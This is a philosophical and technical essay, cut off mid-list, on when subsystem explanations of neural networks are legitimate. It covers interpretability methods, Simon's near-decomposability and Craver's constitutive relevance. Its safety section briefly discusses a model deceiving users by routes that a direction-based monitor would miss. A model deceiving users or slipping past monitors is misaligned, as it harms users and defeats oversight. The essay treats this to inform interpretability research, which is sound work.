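# When it is legitimate to explain a neural network by studying only part of it

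## What it means to explain a network by one of its parts

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through a very large number of simple numerical operations. Developers design the training that adjusts the network's internal settings, called parameters, until its outputs are right, but they do not write the operations by hand and usually do not know how the finished network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

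Researchers in this field typically pick one behaviour, find a few components that seem responsible for it, and offer those as the explanation. This is a subsystem explanation, which cites some parts of the network and leaves out the rest, often billions of parameters. The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, stated as a relation between inputs and outputs. Every explanation omits something, so omission alone is not a fault. But the parts of a network feed into one another, so it takes work to show that the omitted ones did not matter.

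### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96). The model then converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token that might come next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens between a transformer's input and output. Each token position has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream itself does no computing, and it is the only channel through which the layers communicate.

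A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, a head adds to the stream at position i the vector

W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

where A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the matrix W_V selects what the head reads, and W_O determines where in the stream it writes. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up. The other kind of component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, works on each position separately, and its units are the neurons.

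This additive design makes parts easier to study, since one can subtract a single head's output and see what the rest of the model does without it. A head also works in a small region of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of tens of thousands in large models. Two heads can therefore write to separate regions and never interact, or write to the same region and interfere. One has to examine the trained network to find out which has happened.

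### What can count as a part

Most obviously, a part of a network is a component its designers built in, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. A part can also be a direction, meaning a line in the space of a layer's activations (the values its units take on a given input), or a subspace of several dimensions. Directions usually involve many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a stretch of that text can also be a part, since the model computes its later tokens partly from it. Sharkey and colleagues are wary of reading such text as an explanation, because studies have found that it does not entirely match the process that produces the answer.

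Neurons look like the natural choice, and they are often a poor one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can come about. They trained a tiny network to squeeze five features (properties of the input) into two dimensions and then recover them, using the formula

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W compresses the features, its transpose Wᵀ unpacks them, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were rare, it stored more than two by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap makes other features look slightly active when one is active, but rare features are seldom active together, and ReLU removes some of the noise. A version without ReLU never stored more features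 than it had dimensions.

If large models do the same, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated things, as many neurons do. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. A short explanation captured more than half the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 per cent. Some of that failure may be due to GPT-4's limitations. Sharkey and colleagues write that attention heads are no easier to explain. They also caution that superposition may be a useful picture rather than a true account of what large networks do.

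A single neuron may still be the right part to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which changing a single interpretable unit changed a model's behaviour. It recommends treating the choice of part as a hypothesis and testing it against the neighbouring levels. For a selective neuron, this means checking whether the surrounding population carries the same information without it.

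### Decomposition and localization

Biologists began looking for the working parts of undesigned systems long before computer scientists did. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies that life scientists use for this. Decomposition divides a phenomenon into sub-tasks, and localization then assigns each one to a particular part of the system.

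In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) applied these strategies to AI. They argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex system as they would an organism. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that activate each neuron most strongly, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, and traced the connections of the curve-detecting neurons back to the input. They used artificial images to rule out that these neurons respond only to a few particular curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, based on the team's account, and the handmade detectors responded much as the trained ones did. The circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe how it builds lines from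 edge filters and curves from lines.

Kästner and Crook call that last step recomposition. For them, it is the purpose of taking a system apart, because they want to know how the system works as a whole. Many subsystem explanations stop before this step.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the same strategies but sets a stricter standard for localization, requiring the researcher to show that something in the system performs each function in the proposed breakdown. Rabiza adds a language-model case from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers re-described the 512 neurons of a one-layer model as more than 4,000 features, each a combination of neurons. A human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Rabiza concedes that large networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in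 which what each component does depends heavily on many others. Kästner and Crook respond to the same worry by arguing that decomposability comes in degrees, and that only a serious attempt will reveal how decomposable a given network is. Attempts so far have mostly been on easier cases. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

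### Four tools and an invented example

Suppose a small transformer has learned to choose between "is" and "are". After "The keys on the table" it should produce "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Suppose also that three components determine the choice, though an experimenter would not know this beforehand. Head A copies the subject's number (singular or plural) to the last position. Head B does the same, less reliably. A later MLP block, C, reads the number there and raises the score of the matching verb. On a hundred such sentences the model picks the right verb 96 times, where guessing would get 50.

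Ablation means switching a component off or replacing its output with an uninformative value such as its average. When the experimenter ablates head A, the model gets 70 sentences right.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "The keys on the table" and saves head A's output, then runs it on "The key on the table", and the model produces "is". The experimenter repeats the second run, but replaces head A's output with the saved one. If the model now produces "are", head A's output carries information that affects whether the verb is singular or plural. Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. It can't detect what makes the model produce a verb rather than a noun or a comma, because that is the same in both runs.

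Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. For example, an experimenter might take the average change in activations from singular to plural sentences, add it to the residual stream for "The key on the table", and get "are". This shows that adding the direction can produce "are", but not whether the model ordinarily produces "are" that way.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations. In the example, a probe could recover the subject's number at the word "table", where C uses it, and perhaps just as well at the word "on", where no later component uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents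 the word. Hu and colleagues cite similar work on human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object. Probes can suggest where to intervene, but they are useful for little else unless an intervention follows.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Head A explains subject-verb agreement" could mean that head A makes a difference (a contribution claim), that head A is enough (a sufficiency claim), or that nothing outside head A matters (an irrelevance claim). Further ablations in the invented model distinguish these claims.

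| What the experimenter ablates | Right verbs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| Head A | 70 |
| Head B | 88 |
| Block C | 50 |
| Everything except head A | 50 |
| Everything except head A and block C | 88 |

Ablating head A reduces the number of correct answers by 26, so head A contributes. This does not show that the other components are irrelevant, because the drop could be the same whether head A worked with one other component or twenty. Even a larger drop would not show that, since ablating block C reduces the model to guessing and yet head A still matters. To learn whether the other components matter, an experimenter has to intervene on them.

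To test whether a part is sufficient, a researcher runs the reverse experiment, keeping the part and ablating everything else. Head A fails that test on its own. Together with block C, it gets 88 answers right. Whether that is enough depends on how precisely the researcher has stated the phenomenon. Even if it is, head B still matters, because the eight missing answers depend on it. The handmade curve detectors are also evidence of sufficiency. They show that the mechanism Olah's team described is enough to detect curves, but leave open whether InceptionV1 has other ways of doing it.

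Circuit researchers have tests that roughly match the three claims. Sharkey and colleagues list minimality (whether the circuit contains components it could do without), faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour) and completeness (whether anything outside the circuit matters to the task). A common formal definition, which appears in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), combines the first two by defining the best circuit as the smallest set of connections that leaves the behaviour unchanged when all the others are ablated. This definition does not guarantee that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant to the task. If head B were a perfect duplicate of head A, then A with C and B with C would both satisfy the definition, although each circuit would leave out a head that does the same job as one it includes.

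The claim that components are irrelevant also takes the most computation to check. Components can stand in for one another, so ablating them one at a time may miss an effect that appears only when two are ablated together, and a hundred components have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Even finding the smallest sufficient circuit is intractable by naive search. In practice, researchers sample or approximate. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated its hypotheses as conclusions.

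### Why it matters for safety

Testing a model from the outside cannot cover every input it will receive. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ordinary testing had not predicted that a paper label reading "phone", stuck on an apple, would make CLIP classify the apple as a phone, a kind of error that would be dangerous in a weapons scanner. When researchers looked inside CLIP, they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

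Developers would like to do this for worse behaviours, such as deceiving users. Suppose they find a direction that is active when a model misleads people, and build a monitor around it. A contribution claim is enough to make the monitor worth having, and Sharkey and colleagues think that even crude, correlational signals could help evaluators decide where to look. But if the model can also mislead people without using that direction, the monitor will not detect those cases, and deleting the direction will not prevent them. Anyone who wants to say that a model is safe because one part of it is inactive or gone therefore needs the irrelevance claim.

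Philosophers and researchers disagree about when one part of a network can explain its behaviour, and about whether such an explanation is always the right goal. One view, based on Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability, is that researchers may study a part alone when it interacts only weakly with the rest. Another, developed by the philosopher Carl Craver, is that a part belongs to the explanation if experiments show that changing it changes the whole's behaviour and that changing the whole's behaviour changes the part. Others hold that some behaviours belong only to the network as a whole, so no selection of parts will account for them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against looking for one true division of a network, since the useful one depends on whether the researcher wants to control the network's outputs, understand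 how it generalizes or catch it deceiving someone.

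## The view that parts can be studied alone when they interact weakly

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, noticed that scientists constantly treat very complicated things, such as stars or cells, as simple units. Careful scientists can usually do this without reaching wrong conclusions, and Simon tried to explain why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

Simon's explanation starts from hierarchy. He calls a system hierarchical if it consists of subsystems that themselves consist of subsystems, down to some lowest level, even if no part is in charge. For example, cells make up tissues, which make up organs, and families make up villages. The members of a subsystem interact intensely with one another, but they need not be close together, since nerve cells and telephone wires carry strong interactions over long distances. This definition suits neural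 networks because two components that work closely together may be many layers apart.

### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why hierarchies are common. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

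Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus then finishes a little over 40 watches in every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes about nine in ten of his units (0.99¹⁰). Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he loses only about five parts' work when interrupted, while Tempus loses about a hundred. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact count of the expected steps gives a figure closer to 2,000, but the argument still holds. Complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, so most of the complex things we find should be hierarchies.

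Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, consider the objection that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not assemble organisms one component at a time. They reply that Simon's point is about stability. If a system's parts are causally independent, damaging or repairing one leaves the others undisturbed.

### The insulated building

The parable explains where hierarchies come from. To show why they are easy to study, Simon described a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, cubicles in the same room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

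Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. He stated that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change.

The mathematics came from Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j for each degree of difference. If one lists the cubicles room by room, the matrix of these rates has the form

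R = B + εC

where B has its entries in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and εC holds the small rates between rooms. Ando and Simon showed that as the entries outside the blocks approach zero, the system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with one aggregate system that has a single variable for each of them. They took this to justify economists in ignoring weak links when they study one part of an economy.

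*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) states the result for a matrix of probabilities, which one can picture as the chances of a marker hopping from one position to another. After fairly few multiplications of the matrix by itself, the rows within each diagonal block become almost identical, so the marker's starting position within its block no longer matters. The block it started in stops mattering only after many more multiplications.

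### Four rooms, and then a hundred more

An example with four rooms illustrates both propositions. Rooms 1 and 2 exchange heat at rate 1, as do rooms 3 and 4. Rooms 2 and 3 exchange heat at rate 0.01.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| Room 3 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| Room 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Each room's temperature T_i changes according to

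dT_i/dt = Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i)

Let d be the difference T₁ − T₂. Subtracting the equation for room 2 from the equation for room 1 gives

dd/dt = −2d + 0.01(T₂ − T₃)

The second term is tiny, so d shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in 0.5 time units. Now let D be the average of rooms 1 and 2 minus the average of rooms 3 and 4. Only the weak link can change D, and once each pair has evened out,

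dD/dt ≈ −0.01D

so D takes about 100 time units to shrink by the same proportion.

Suppose the rooms start at 40, 20, 20 and 0 degrees. After 2 time units, rooms 1 and 2 are both within half a degree of 30, and rooms 3 and 4 are within half a degree of 10. Someone who knew nothing about rooms 3 and 4 could have predicted the temperatures of rooms 1 and 2 almost perfectly. After 100 time units, the pairs are at about 23.7 and 16.3 degrees, and that person's prediction is badly wrong. One temperature per pair is still enough, though, because treating each pair as a single room gives a slow rate of 0.01, close to the exact rate of 0.00995 for all four rooms.

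Now connect each of the four rooms to 100 outside rooms, at rate 0.01 each, and hold the outside rooms at fixed temperatures. If Ō is their average temperature, the equation for room 1 becomes

dT₁/dt = (T₂ − T₁) + (Ō − T₁)

The outside now affects room 1 as strongly as room 2 does. The average of each pair approaches Ō in about 1 time unit, while differences within a pair take about a third of a unit to fade. These two times used to differ by a factor of 200, and now they differ by a factor of 3. One has to add up the links to the outside to detect this change, because none is stronger than 0.01, and anyone who checked them one at a time would still conclude that the pairs were nearly independent.

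The effect on the pair also depends on whether the outside rooms' temperatures vary together. If each varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, their average has a standard deviation of only 1 degree, so the pair's surroundings stay almost constant. If they all warm and cool together, their average has the full standard deviation of 10 degrees.

### Nearly and minimally decomposable systems

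Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, contrast nearly decomposable systems with minimally decomposable ones. In a nearly decomposable system, what a part does depends mostly on its own make-up, so a researcher can learn its function by studying it separately. In a minimally decomposable system, the organization of the whole helps to determine what each part does. The parts still differ in function, but a researcher may not discover a part's function by isolating it. There are many intermediate cases. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a continuum from aggregates, which can be completely decomposed, to integrated systems, which cannot.

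Researchers can assign functions to regions of the brain even when those regions interact strongly. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, cites a model of the macaque's visual system with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Most run in both directions. Even so, some regions process colour, others shape and others movement. Bechtel argues that the parts of a mechanism need only "first-order independence", which is enough for a researcher to say what each part does and is compatible with strong interaction.

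The philosopher Wimsatt quotes the biologist Richard Levins on a harder case. In some systems, the subsystems have evolved together and are "not even obviously separable", so it is hard to decide what the relevant subsystems are. A neural network's components also develop together, since training adjusts all of them from the start.

If a part is nearly independent of the rest of the system, a researcher can say what it contributes and also, to a good approximation, that the rest is irrelevant. In a minimally decomposable system, the researcher may still be right about what the part contributes but would usually be wrong to call the rest irrelevant.

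### A network that does not settle

Simon's propositions describe systems that settle down over time because the same matrix acts on them repeatedly. A transformer computing one token applies each layer only once, and each layer has its own weights. Applying Simon's idea to a network therefore requires a substitute for the short and the long run.

Depth is an obvious candidate. Heads in the same layer cannot influence one another within that layer, so any influence has to build up over later layers. But Simon's second proposition does not carry over. One thermometer per room is enough because heat spreads through the room and erases the differences between cubicles. The residual stream need not erase differences in this way, so a head in layer 90 can read a detail that a head wrote in layer 5, as long as no component in between has cancelled it.

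Time matters when a model writes more than one token, because the network runs again on the longer text and a weak influence can grow. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a component with a very small effect can decide which one the model writes, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

Components can also interact during training, when the best adjustment to one may depend on the current state of the others. If this dependence is weak, the components learn almost independently, but they may still interact strongly in the trained network. For example, one attention head may learn its function independently of a second head, which later comes to depend completely on the first head's output.

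To explain a finished network, the range of inputs seems the most useful substitute. A researcher chooses a set of inputs and asks how much one part's contribution depends on the state of the others across that set. Ablation provides a simple measure:

interaction of A and B = cost of ablating both − cost of ablating A − cost of ablating B

In the invented subject-verb model, ablating head A loses 26 correct answers and ablating head B loses 8. Ablating both loses 46, because block C then has no usable input and the model answers at chance. That is 12 more than the two separate losses combined, an interaction almost half as large as head A's own effect. The heads are therefore not weakly coupled on this task, even though neither depends on the other's output. On this reading, Simon's short run corresponds to the ordinary inputs and his long run to all the inputs the model might ever receive.

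White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, thinks near-decomposability is the wrong standard, at least for the chains of reactions that biochemists study. According to White, a biochemist who isolates part of a chain needs to know whether that part follows the same causal laws alone as it does in place, and often it may not. Transformer components do follow the same laws alone, because their weights are fixed after training. A head therefore computes the same function of its inputs whatever the rest of the network does.

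This is a real advantage over biology, though perhaps smaller than it looks. Researchers cannot describe what a head does with every possible vector, so they describe what it does with the vectors it usually receives, and other components produce most of what those vectors contain.

### The shared stream

All of a transformer's components share one residual stream, which might seem to rule out weak coupling. Simon met a similar difficulty in economics. The price of a good depends mainly on a few other prices, so an economy looks nearly decomposable, except that household consumption has strong links to almost every industry. Simon thought the idea of near decomposability needed only a slight change to account for this.

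Two components interact through the residual stream only to the extent that one writes to the subspace the other reads from, so components that share the stream may still interact weakly.

But weak links can add up here, as they did in the building. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, and each head's W_V matrix reads from a 128-dimensional subspace. If an earlier head writes in a random direction, on average 1/96 of its output's squared length falls in the subspace that a later head reads, or about a tenth of the output's length. The outputs of 96 unrelated heads, one layer's worth, would together put as much squared length there as a single head writing entirely within the subspace. If the outputs lined up inside it, about ten would be enough. Trained heads do not write in random directions, so the real interference could be much smaller or larger. The calculation shows only that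 a researcher cannot establish weak coupling by checking pairs of heads.

Researchers who want separate channels can build them into the network. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) proposes a design that restricts how information mixes in the stream, and contrasts it with standard transformers, where researchers have to disentangle overlapping computations afterwards. *Beyond Components* (2025) keeps the standard design and divides heads and MLP blocks into directions. It concludes that a single component can carry several sub-functions in overlapping subspaces, and that transformer computation is "not strictly modular".

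Weakly coupled parts may still exist, since their boundaries could cut across heads and blocks. In Simon's example, the boundaries were the walls of a building, so he already knew where they were. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, points out that the matrix of a real complex system usually does not have neat blocks. Yang suggests sorting the interactions by order of magnitude and looking for subsystems at each level of strength, but admits that deciding where one level ends and the next begins takes knowledge of the subject.

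In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) look for parts among a network's parameters instead of its activations. Their method recovered a known two-step circuit in a toy model and found parts of GPT-2-small that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

### Links that matter only on rare inputs

The rates in Simon's building are constant, but the strength of a link in a transformer depends on the input. The model computes the attention weights A_ij afresh for every text, and a neuron with a ReLU is active on only some inputs. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about Simon's later writing, singles out non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability.

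Suppose the subject-verb model has another block that reverses the verb when the sentence contains a particular surname and otherwise does nothing. If the surname occurs in one sentence in 10,000, ablating the block changes 0.01 per cent of answers on average. A researcher with a hundred test sentences would almost certainly see no effect, but the block determines the answer whenever the surname appears. Wimsatt warns against this kind of mistake in biology, comparing it to concluding that a curve is straight because a straight line fits it well near one point.

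Averaging over links can mislead in the same way. Rathkopf (2015), in *Network Representation & Complex Systems*, describes simulations by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz of a disease spreading through a population. At first each person had contact only with near neighbours. Watts and Strogatz then rewired a very small share of the contacts at random. The population stayed almost as clustered as before, meaning that two contacts of one person were almost as likely to be in contact with each other. But the average number of steps between two people fell steeply, and diseases the clusters had contained could now cause large epidemics.

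So anyone who claims that part of a network is nearly independent should specify the inputs for which this is true. A sample of ordinary text may be enough to support such a claim about subject-verb agreement, but it is a poor basis for one about deception, which developers fear partly because it might appear only in unusual circumstances.

### Does training favour weakly coupled parts?

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of conceivable systems. He expected to find them because evolution favours them, so anyone who expects them in neural networks needs a reason to think that training also favours them.

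The watchmaker argument does not transfer directly to training, because nothing falls apart between updates. Training computes how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error, then changes all the parameters together. But a version of the argument may survive. Simon (2002) later argued that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster under mutation and natural selection. Training also works by small changes, and it computes the effect of changing each parameter as if the others stayed fixed. When parameters interact strongly, that assumption fails sooner, and improving one part can spoil another. Training should therefore progress more steadily when parts are weakly coupled.

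Parts of a network may also interact weakly because of what the network learns. Simon proposed, in his "empty world hypothesis", that most things have only weak connections with most other things. If so, linking golf with French grammar would do little to help a model predict text about the world, and separate machinery for the two would do no harm.

Bechtel cites a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) trained a system of three networks, with a fourth that chose which of them should respond to each input. The task was to report either what a letter was or where it was. During training, one network took over the location task and another, with an extra layer of units, took over identification, though nobody had assigned them these tasks. However, the networks were built as separate units, so the result shows that training can make use of existing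 divisions, but not that it will create them.

However, ordinary training rewards correct outputs and usually doesn't penalize links between components. In a brain, signals take longer to travel farther. Bechtel quotes the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's suggestion that, because nerve signals are slow, very rapid processes are best handled within a small region. A transformer's head can read an output from fifty layers back as easily as one from the layer before, so a transformer lacks this pressure towards local processing.

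Limited space also pushes a network towards superposition, which works when features rarely occur together. Features rarely occur together when the world is "empty" in Simon's sense, so this emptiness could lead a network to keep two subjects functionally separate while storing them in the same place.

*Complex systems* (2011), a blog post about social complexity, notes that Simon's expectation depends on a system having either a designer or a history of natural selection. A city mostly has neither, and its crime rates, schools and house prices may all affect one another strongly. A trained network falls somewhere in between, because training selects for performance but no engineer lays out the internal parts so that other people can understand them.

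The arguments for weak coupling seem strongest where the task divides into sub-tasks and mixing them would cause errors. They are weaker where sub-tasks share a lot of information, as they probably do in most reasoning about people. Neither set of arguments can replace measurement, and researchers have begun to measure how separable trained networks are. Holists argue that some behaviours would belong only to the whole network even if parts of it were separable.

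### What researchers are able to find

Simon saw a difficulty with his own evidence. He wrote that any important systems that are complex without being hierarchical may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people have. He did not settle how far we understand the world because it is hierarchical, and how far it only looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the rest. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, because of his argument from evolution.

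Interpretability research has the same difficulty, and it is more severe there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes the field's usual procedure as breaking the network into components, then describing them, then testing the description. This procedure is likely to fail when a behaviour depends on thousands of small interactions, and researchers are less likely to publish a failed attempt than a circuit they have found.

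Suppose 20 out of 100 behaviours depend on weakly coupled parts, and researchers explain 16 of those but only 4 of the other 80. Of the 20 explanations they publish, 16 will involve weakly coupled parts. A reader of the literature would conclude that 80% of behaviours depend on weakly coupled parts, when only 20% do. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate them, researchers would have to choose behaviours before knowing whether they can explain them, and report how many they failed to explain.

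## The view that experiments decide which parts belong to a mechanism

Weak coupling makes it safe to study a part alone, but it does not determine which parts an explanation should include. A head may be irrelevant to the behaviour even if it is nearly independent of the rest of the network, or essential even if it interacts strongly with many components. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed using experiments to decide which parts to include. He was writing about neuroscience, where a part may be a brain region, a neuron or a molecule.

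Craver uses the term "constitutive relevance" for the relation between a mechanism's working parts and the phenomenon they make up. He thinks a good explanation describes all the relevant parts and no others, so he needed one test for including a part and another for excluding it.

### Mutual manipulability

To show that a part is relevant, an experimenter must be able to change the whole's behaviour by changing the part, and vice versa. Craver called this mutual manipulability. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate it with a moving car in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*. If the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, the engine slows and so does the car. If something drags on the car, the engine works harder. The engine therefore belongs to the mechanism of the car's movement.

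If both manipulations fail, that is enough to show that the part is irrelevant. This leaves open the cases where only one succeeds.

| Does changing the part change the behaviour? | Does changing the behaviour change the part? | Example from biology | Counterpart in the subject-verb model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The hippocampus of a mouse finding its way through a maze | Head A | Relevant |
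| No | No | The mouse's stomach | A head that responds only to dates | Irrelevant |
| No | Yes | Blood flow in the brain during a mental task | A head that copies the subject's number to a place where no later component reads it | Undecided |
| Yes | No | The heartbeat during a mental task | A block that adds the same vector on every prompt, without which block C fails | Undecided |

Craver gives blood flow as an example of a mere correlate. It regularly changes when people perform a mental task, which is why brain scanners can use it. Craver rules it out as a component because preventing the increase in blood flow would not prevent anyone from performing the task (passage quoted in Baumgartner and Casini 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*).

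That seems right, but it does not follow from Craver's test for irrelevance, which requires both manipulations to fail. Only one fails here, because performing the task does change the blood flow. Baumgartner and Casini take such passages as evidence that Craver really treats mutual manipulability as a requirement, which would exclude any part that fails either manipulation. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer that he offered only a sufficient condition, and that a mixed result does not settle whether the part belongs to the mechanism.

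Interpretability researchers can expect mixed results when they test whether a component belongs to a mechanism. If a head's activity changes with the behaviour but ablating the head doesn't affect the behaviour, the head may only correlate with it, like blood flow in the brain, or another component may have compensated for the head's loss. Varying the behaviour and ablating the head cannot distinguish these cases.

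### The impossibility objection

Michael Baumgartner, Lorenzo Casini and Alexander Gebharter argue that the top-down half of Craver's test, in which the experimenter changes the whole to see whether the part changes, requires an experiment that nobody could perform. Baumgartner and Gebharter give the full proof in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*.

The argument starts from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which Craver built his test. For Woodward, X causes Y if someone could change Y by an ideal intervention on X. An intervention is ideal only if it affects Y only through X. A doctor who gives patients a pill and also changes their diet has not intervened ideally, because the diet might explain any improvement.

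1. The top-down half requires an ideal intervention on the whole, which changes the part only by way of the whole.
2. A whole's behaviour cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes. Philosophers say that the whole supervenes on its parts.
3. So whatever changes the whole also changes a part, and there are three ways this could happen:
   - intervention → whole → part
   - intervention → part → whole
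   - part ← intervention → whole
4. An arrow between whole and part would make them cause and effect. But the part lies inside the whole, and causes must be distinct from their effects. Craver and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis on this point: speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half.
5. That leaves the arrangement in which the intervention reaches the part and the whole by separate routes, and such an intervention is not ideal.

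If belonging to a mechanism requires ideal top-down interventions, then nothing belongs to any mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch causes both the folding and the release of potassium in the plant's cells, which is part of the folding. It does not cause the release by first folding the leaf.

The same is true of a transformer. When an experimenter changes "key" to "keys", the new word affects head A through the earlier layers, and head A's new output helps to produce the new verb. The change in the model's agreement behaviour does not come first and cause the change in head A. The experiment therefore shows an effect of the prompt on the head, not an effect of the whole on the head, and it is hard to see what the latter would be.

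### Replies to the objection

In a 2015 paper, Woodward changed his definition of an intervention so that someone who intervenes on X need not hold fixed the things on which X supervenes. An intervention on a whole can therefore count even if it also has effects through the parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter think this leads to a contradiction, because a whole and a part that are mutually manipulable would then count as causes of each other, which mechanists deny.

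They suggest a repair that requires a cause to change before its effect, but a problem with the evidence remains. If every intervention changes the part and the whole by separate routes, the two will change together whether or not the part helps make up the whole. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that no single experiment, however well controlled, could establish constitutive relevance.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini doubts that there are two routes. Someone who pushes a cart full of groceries moves the cart and the groceries with the same push. In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, he adds that scientists perform these manipulations all the time, so an argument that they are impossible must be flawed. He would describe a top-down experiment as changing the input to the whole and detecting the effect on the part.

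In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel divides the phenomenon into stages. Her example is a mouse swimming in a pool of cloudy liquid until it finds a hidden platform. The mouse's starting point affects what its hippocampus does a moment later, which affects when the mouse finds the platform. Krickel counts a part as relevant if an earlier stage of the phenomenon causes the part's activity, and that activity causes a later stage. The part's activity and these stages happen at different times, so they can be cause and effect. The stomach of a healthy mouse normally meets neither condition. A transformer has such stages built in, because its layers run in a fixed order.

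### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver revised his own account in 2021 with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich. They describe a phenomenon by its input and output, as interpretability researchers usually do. A part is constitutively relevant if the input affects the output at least partly by affecting that part, a relation they call causal betweenness. On this account, a top-down experiment consists of supplying the input and observing the part, so it does not require intervening on a whole.

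Their main example is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. One of the neurons that sense the touch is called ALML. Four conditions together are enough to show that such a neuron belongs to the mechanism:

1. Inhibition: when the experimenter touches the head but disables the neuron, the worm does not back up, or backs up differently.
2. Stimulation: when the experimenter activates the neuron directly, the worm backs up.
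3. Activation: when the experimenter touches the head and the worm backs up, the neuron is active.
4. Matching: the neuron's activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and the ranges overlap.

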